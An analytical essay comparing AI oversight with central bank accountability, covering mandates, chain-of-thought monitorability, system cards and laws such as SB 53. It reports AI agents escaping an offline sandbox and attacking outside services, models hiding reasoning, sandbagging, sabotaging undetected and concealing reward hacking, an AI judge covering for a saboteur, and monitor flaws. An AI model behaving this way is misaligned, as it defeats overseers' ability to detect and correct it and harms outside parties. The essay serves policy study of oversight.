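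Overseers can detect some of these failures far sooner than a parliament can detect bad monetary policy. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But a software agent can do a lot in that time, and nobody can take back a stolen password or a leaked file, whereas a parliament that learns of a mistake after a year can usually still correct the policy.

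### What administrative law suggests

Legislatures already delegate to many agencies whose goals are vaguer than a central bank's. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which governs such agencies. The paper is about delegation in which AI systems help to decide how people should govern AI, but several of its lessons apply more widely.

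Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and must be explicit if it hands over a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep some decisions for themselves, such as those about the use of autonomous AI in the military. Agencies must also consider the evidence, give their real reasons and let the public comment on proposed rules. A court can check whether an agency has followed these steps even if the judges can't tell whether its decision was correct.

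One of his examples is a developer that has to decide when a model's abilities call for a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose the threshold under clear instructions, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. This is close to the narrower job for the health adviser.

A 2% inflation target easily qualifies as an intelligible principle. "Improve the nation's health" might too, because American courts have seldom struck down a law for being too vague. The test is therefore weaker than it sounds, and the better lesson for a general agent is to delegate for specific and limited purposes. An employer could authorise access to one database for one afternoon instead of access to all the company's systems. This makes the agent less convenient, but withholding a password protects a database better than giving the agent an instruction it might disregard.

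Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. Its main weakness is that administrative law assumes agencies will obey court rulings against them. Officials have careers and reputations to lose, and judges can hold them in contempt. An AI system faces no such penalties, so its obedience depends on its training and on the technical limits placed on it.

### Who writes the mandate

A user who gives an agent a task and lets it choose the steps has granted it something like instrument independence. But the user sets only part of the goal, because the developer has already decided which tasks the agent will refuse and how far it should consider other people. OpenAI publishes rules of this kind in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in the constitution for its Claude models. Both documents rank some considerations above others, much as the Bank of England's mandate ranks price stability above growth.

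In central banking terms, the developer has goal independence, and more of it than the ECB, whose objective is set by treaty. Laws forbid developers to do certain things, but no legislature has told them what their models should be for. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI decides who counts as high risk and which requests to refuse them, though the precaution may be sensible. It also set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, and did the assessment itself.

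A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

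This looks like time inconsistency. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is remote, but it becomes harder to keep once a pause would let rivals catch up. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one, and that revising a policy openly is better than quietly ignoring it. Both points are reasonable, but Rogoff's warning about vague escape clauses still applies to an exception for companies without a "significant" lead, particularly if the company judges its own lead.

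The FOMC has also rewritten its own strategy, but it couldn't drop the goal of stable prices, which Congress had set. Anthropic could remove its pledge because no outside body had written it. Caputo warns against letting agencies define their own objectives without oversight, a warning that currently applies to AI developers at least as much as to their models. A legislature could adopt the British arrangement, in which the law sets the objective and a minister publishes more detailed limits, though the minister would need expert help to write limits that made technical sense.

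### Should an AI system be more cautious than its users?

Rogoff's argument for a conservative central banker does not justify making an AI system more cautious than the people who use it. His argument depends on a commitment problem, and without one the best central banker shares the public's preferences. The case for deferring to AI is based on expertise, and someone who only lacks knowledge needs an agent with the same preferences and better information. For example, a patient willing to accept a risky operation does not benefit from a surgeon who is more cautious than they are.

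Users sometimes have commitment problems. Suppose a company promises its customers that its AI agent will never open their private files. The night before a deadline, the agent finds that one of those files would let it finish the work, and the manager is willing to let it look. Customers who foresee this will be reluctant to hand over their files. An agent that refuses even the manager makes the promise believable, as Rogoff's banker does. McCallum's objection applies too, because if the manager can switch off the refusal in seconds, customers have the same reason to doubt that it will stay on.

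Another reason for caution is that users don't bear all the harm an agent causes. Hugging Face had no part in the security exercise that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. An agent that gave proper weight to outsiders' interests would be more cautious than a careless user but no more cautious than society as a whole, so this isn't Rogoff's argument either.

Caution can also make up for an agent's poor judgement. Suppose the delay from asking permission does one unit of harm and an unauthorised action does 50. The agent should ask whenever the chance that an action is unauthorised is above 2%. If it underestimates this chance tenfold, it will see a 10% risk as 1%, expect 0.5 units of harm and go ahead without asking. Its designers could correct this by making it treat the harm as 500 units. It would then ask whenever its own estimate was above 0.2%, which means a true risk of 2%.

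This resembles Rogoff's solution, in which different preferences offset a known bias, and it has a similar drawback. If a later version of the agent estimates risks correctly but keeps the old setting, it will ask permission at a true risk of 0.2%. Users who face dozens of pointless questions a day may start to approve everything without reading it. Slightly too much caution does little harm, because the extra questions concern actions where asking was almost worthwhile, but a large excess produces the "laziness" that OpenAI was trying to remove.

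"Cautious" also needs a more specific definition than doing less, because doing less can cause harm. In 2022, the simulated FOMC cautiously favoured smaller rate rises than the Fed chose, even though inflation was already far above target. A health adviser that always waits for more evidence will delay some treatments that would have saved lives. The argument for extra caution is strongest for actions that are irreversible or might exceed the agent's authority.

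An agent's willingness to ask permission could even help people judge whether it shares their goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reason that a badly aligned system loses more from human intervention, because people would change more of what it does, so seeking their input might be a good sign. They add that counting the requests wouldn't be enough, since a system could ask often about steps where it already agrees with people but not about steps where it disagrees.

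## Whether disclosure can hold an AI system to its mandate

When a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee signs an explanation of their vote, Parliament assumes that the explanation contains at least part of the real reason, that an MP with some help can follow it, and that somebody can question the member and eventually replace them. A legislature supervising an AI system through its published reasoning would have to make the same assumptions about the system. These assumptions can fail even for people, as when a governor votes out of fear of dismissal.

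### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A language model usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. This chain of thought resembles the transcript of a meeting with one member, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves it out. Researchers use the term monitorability for how easy a model is to monitor in this way.

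In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention what changed their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen only an argument about the question.

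Those figures probably understate how useful the chain of thought is. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing much down, but it needs to write out its reasoning on harder tasks, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. A monitor also doesn't need a full account of the model's reasons, only enough to raise suspicion. But monitoring works only while models can't do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning and can't control what that writing reveals.

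In early 2026, models seemed to have very little control over their own reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave models more than 14,000 tasks, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word four more times after noting that it had used it.

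OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was much better at controlling its own reasoning, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes it could also commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text, which suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

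A model that hides its intentions on request may never do so on its own, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the loss of monitorability makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose a model commits 100 violations and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If monitors catch 90% of the violations it mentions and 20% of the others, they catch 76. If the next model also commits 100 but mentions only 40, the same monitors catch 48. Recorded violations fall by more than a third, although the model behaves no better. This could explain some of the drop in serious flags that OpenAI reported for Astra, to the extent that OpenAI's monitors relied on the reasoning. Tests that check only what an agent did, such as whether it attacked a computer outside its permitted targets, avoid this problem.

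Part of the concern about Astra is its looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more of its work without writing anything down. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

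OpenAI's own research suggests that models will become harder to monitor. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that better basic training and some changes in architecture help models to reason without notes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, can make models better at controlling the notes they write. The study from early 2026 had found that one common kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the training. Pachocki calls the measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December the British government's AI Security Institute agreed, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

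A narrow mandate that limits an AI system to one tool also limits the damage it can do, but it leaves overseers with less evidence apart from the system's own explanation. This is a problem because monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong, according to *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). A coding agent leaves a trail of commands and files that monitors can inspect, but a model that sets interest rates produces one number. A rate of 4% looks the same whether the model chose it to control inflation or to please the president.

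### Why OpenAI keeps its graders away from the reasoning

FOMC members voiced less disagreement once they knew transcripts of their meetings would become public. OpenAI tries to avoid a similar effect in training. The models it uses to grade another model's work are not supposed to score the chain of thought.

In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model being trained on programming tasks learned to cheat on the tests that checked its code. The cheating was often explicit in its written reasoning. When researchers penalised the model for mentions of cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave them out but went on cheating.

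In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown graders the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also let an outside group, Redwood Research, examine the evidence. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

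People and AI models both have less reason to be candid if a reader can reward or punish them for what they say. To protect candour, Kevin Warsh advised the Bank of England to leave the first day of its meetings unrecorded.

FOMC members changed their behaviour because they knew about the transcripts, but training can change a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't know that a grader is reading it. If the grader gives higher scores to innocent-looking reasoning, training makes that kind of reasoning more common. Reading a finished model's reasoning doesn't alter the model, so overseers can read all of it immediately. A central bank may need to delay its transcripts for years to protect discussion, but an AI developer mainly needs to ensure that its monitors' findings don't affect the training scores.

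This separation is hard to maintain. A developer that finds a bad thought in a model's reasoning will want to fix the model, but retraining it until the monitor flags nothing may only teach it to keep such thoughts out of what it writes. Models can also react to a monitor they know about. In the early 2026 study, telling models about a monitor increased their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points, though from a low level.

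If a legislature fined developers whenever a model's reasoning contained something alarming, developers would have a reason to train such reasoning away, and the legislature would lose that warning. It would be better to penalise harmful actions and any failure to investigate or report suspicious reasoning.

### Rost's argument about checks that fail together

Even an honest explanation is of little use to a reader who can't judge it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody noticed this assumption because it had always been true.

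Central banks are his example of accountability that works despite a gap in expertise. Following Bovens, he divides accountability into transparency, answerability and exposure to sanctions. A central bank can be weak on one of these and strong on the others. For example, a bank that publishes little may still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians may still be able to replace its governor. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because, with the help of staff economists, they can see whether inflation is on target and can tell a good answer from a poor one.

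Rost argues that all three checks weaken together if an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on someone being able to judge the system's work. Published reasoning doesn't help people who can't follow it, and testimony doesn't help a committee that can't tell whether an answer is good. He thinks sanctions are the easiest of the three to preserve, but doubts they would work on a system that could get around them.

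If three checks each fail independently 20% of the time, all three fail together less than 1% of the time. But if they all depend on the same ability, and overseers lack it 20% of the time, all three fail together 20% of the time.

Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. In a 2016 case in Wisconsin, the maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, kept its method secret to protect its business. Anyone could have understood the method if the company had published it. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not understand it even with full access to it. Better tools for inspecting models might solve the problem of hidden reasoning, but not that of incomprehensible reasoning.

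Rost considers the objection that he builds in his result by judging a superhuman system against standards drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions and that central banks largely meet the standard for accountability. This is a reasonable answer, but another part of his argument is close to circular. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the usual forms of oversight, so their failure under a radical gap is unsurprising, and his claim that they fail together is more interesting.

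Rost may also overstate how independent the checks on central banks are. In 2021 legislators relied on forecasts that proved badly wrong, so they had little basis for asking hard questions or replacing anyone. The Bank of England later chose the expert who reviewed its forecasting. The problem he raises therefore seems to exist already in a milder form, and legislatures have lived with it because they could eventually see from inflation that something had gone wrong.

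Overseers can sanction an AI system by switching it off even if they don't understand it, but without that understanding they can't tell when they should. They could easily switch off a good system after some bad luck, much as a legislature might dismiss a good rate-setting committee.

### Track records, rival systems and verifiable decisions

Rost takes seriously the reply that we often trust experts because they have usually been right, even when we can't follow their reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and a track record could show that it does. But people would need to judge the record independently, and a very capable system might influence the measures they use.

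A good record can also take a long time to build. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs to see about 3,000 tasks completed without a failure. A coding agent might complete that many in a day, but a system that set interest rates eight times a year would take 375 years.

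Even a long record may not predict how an AI system will handle its next task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. Developers also replace their models every few months, and it is unclear how much an old model's record applies to its replacement. Some failures also come to light late. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) notes that independent researchers only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems.

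Rival AI systems could also check each other, since they might understand work that no legislator could. Rost agrees that several systems would be safer than one. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes one way to do this. One model proposes a change, another reviews it with access to the original evidence, and a separate gate decides whether it needs further approval. A program with limited powers then carries out the change, and an auditor later looks for gradual increases in the system's authority.

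But rival systems may have the same faults. In a simulation that DeBardeleben cites, an Anthropic research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report it because it shared the objection. Models from different companies might disagree more, though they learn from similar data by similar methods. The Lords committee complained of a similar lack of intellectual diversity among the Bank of England's economists. Rival systems are most useful as checkers when they can point to evidence people can verify, such as an error in a calculation. If two systems disagree about something no human can assess, a legislator still has to choose which to believe.

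The best reply to Rost is to delegate only decisions whose results people can verify, which he suggests as a possible way forward. A legislature could check a health adviser's forecast of waiting times, but not its judgement about how much to spend on dementia care. Interest rate decisions fall between the two. Inflation is measurable, but many other things affect it, and the results of a rate change arrive late.

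This restriction rules out problems where people can't check the answer, and superhuman ability may be most valuable on those. Checking afterwards is also not enough if a mistake is irreversible. But the restriction keeps some accountability even when the AI system's written reasoning is misleading, which none of the arrangements based on disclosure alone can do.

### An agent with nothing to lose

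An AI system has no career or reputation to lose, and DeBardeleben argues that this makes delegating to it different from delegating to a person, even if it behaves well. His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a numerical check so that the program finishes, which would hide the problem. A scientist tempted to do this knows that it could harm them later, but a model faces no such consequences. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the penalties fall on the people and companies around it.

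One answer is that nobody expects an autopilot to have a stake in the flight, and we hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible instead. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but points out that liability usually takes effect after the harm. Fear of a lawsuit prevents harm only if the company turns it into controls that operate before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and a way to undo changes.

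Giving AI systems something to lose could backfire. A system that wanted to keep its job might conceal errors or resist being switched off, as DeBardeleben warns. Human officials hide mistakes for the same reason, but they can't copy themselves or work at the speed of software.

The theory of central banking suggests that the lack of a stake matters less in some arrangements than in others. Walsh's contract works only if the banker cares about the penalty, whereas Rogoff's conservative banker needs no penalty. An AI system resembles Rogoff's banker because its behaviour in use depends on dispositions it acquired in training. Overseers therefore have to get those dispositions right before the system is used, and they can't fully verify that they have.

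Because an AI rate-setter has nothing to lose, a president can't intimidate it with a personal investigation, as he might a central banker by ordering an inquiry into their mortgage. But he can put pressure on the company that trains it, which has contracts, licences and executives to protect. A law that protected an AI rate-setter from political interference would therefore have to protect the people who can change its instructions.

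### System cards and embedded evaluators

AI developers already publish documents that serve some of the same purposes as a central bank's minutes. A system card, for example, describes how a company tested a new model and what it found. The table shows the closest AI counterparts to the main ways of holding a central bank to account.

| Central bank | AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
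| Minutes and forecasts | System cards | The developer reports on the model and chooses most of the tests |
| Hearings | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators question the company, mostly in private |
| Legal duties to publish | California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | The duties fall on the developer, not the model |
| Dismissal | Withdrawing the model | The developer usually decides |

Astra's system card is a good example of candour. In it, OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported on the day of the release. The card also has a public change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI added to its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected results from a health evaluation that it had set up wrongly. These corrections are a reason to trust the card more,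 but also a reason for customers not to treat the first version as final.

A system card's weakness is that the company being judged writes it. A central bank also writes its own forecasts, but outsiders can compare them with official inflation figures, whereas no statistics office publishes how often a model exceeds its authority.

Embedded evaluators could partly fill this gap. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its code and staff. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

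- Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that planned it.

An outsider who can only send questions to the finished model can do little to check the claims about training and internal use, so Apollo, whose work is testing models, argues for deep and lasting access.

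Researchers with such access found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot in July and August, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The research groups METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had company devices and an escort. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, though the evaluators haven't verified this. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

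This is similar to Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting, which also improved an institution that had invited the review. But Bernanke's full report was public, and Parliament could question the governor about it. Some secrecy is reasonable at an AI company, because a detailed description of a monitoring flaw would help attackers. The full report could still go to a regulator or a legislative committee that can keep secrets, so that someone outside the company can decide whether its response is adequate.

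Human review inside the companies is also less independent than it looks, because agents submit code with their own account of what they did, and reviewers tend to accept that account. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis of this problem by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. OpenAI's monitors cover about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but their review arrives about half an hour later, by which time someone may have approved the change.

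### What the law adds

Without a law, a company can stop publishing when disclosure becomes inconvenient, much as Warsh withdrew most of the Fed's guidance. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries. OpenAI publishes a governance framework meant to satisfy this law and the EU's AI Act.

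As passed, SB 53 didn't require an independent audit, although developers have to say how far they used outside evaluators. The EU law goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a powerful general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers are the closest counterpart to a legislature's power over a central bank, because they let a body outside the company obtain information, question the company and impose consequences.

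Legal duties work only if somebody carries them out. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that public documents don't name anyone responsible for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. They found a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit has finished, but none that can withdraw it. The companies may have assigned these duties and powers internally. But a parliamentary committee can summon the governor of the Bank of England by name, and a regulator should be able to summon whoever can switch a model off in the same way.

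OpenAI itself says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It describes the rigorous safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power as a goal. A legal standard for monitorability would also help, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind one that doesn't. The standard should test whether monitors catch misbehaviour, since a rule that only required models to write out their reasoning could easily be met with reasoning that reveals nothing.

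### When central banks use AI themselves

Central banks already face a small version of this problem, because their staff use AI. American rules require federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and the Fed's board publishes such a list. Congress can learn from a list that staff use a model to search documents or write code, but not whether a model's forecast changed anyone's vote.

For routine work, that is probably enough. If a model's forecast or recommendation influences the policy rate, the committee should disclose more, including what the model recommended, how that differed from the staff's view, and why members accepted or rejected it. The Bank of England could put this in the signed explanations that its committee members already publish. If a member wrote only that the model had recommended a rise, Parliament would have no reasoning to question.
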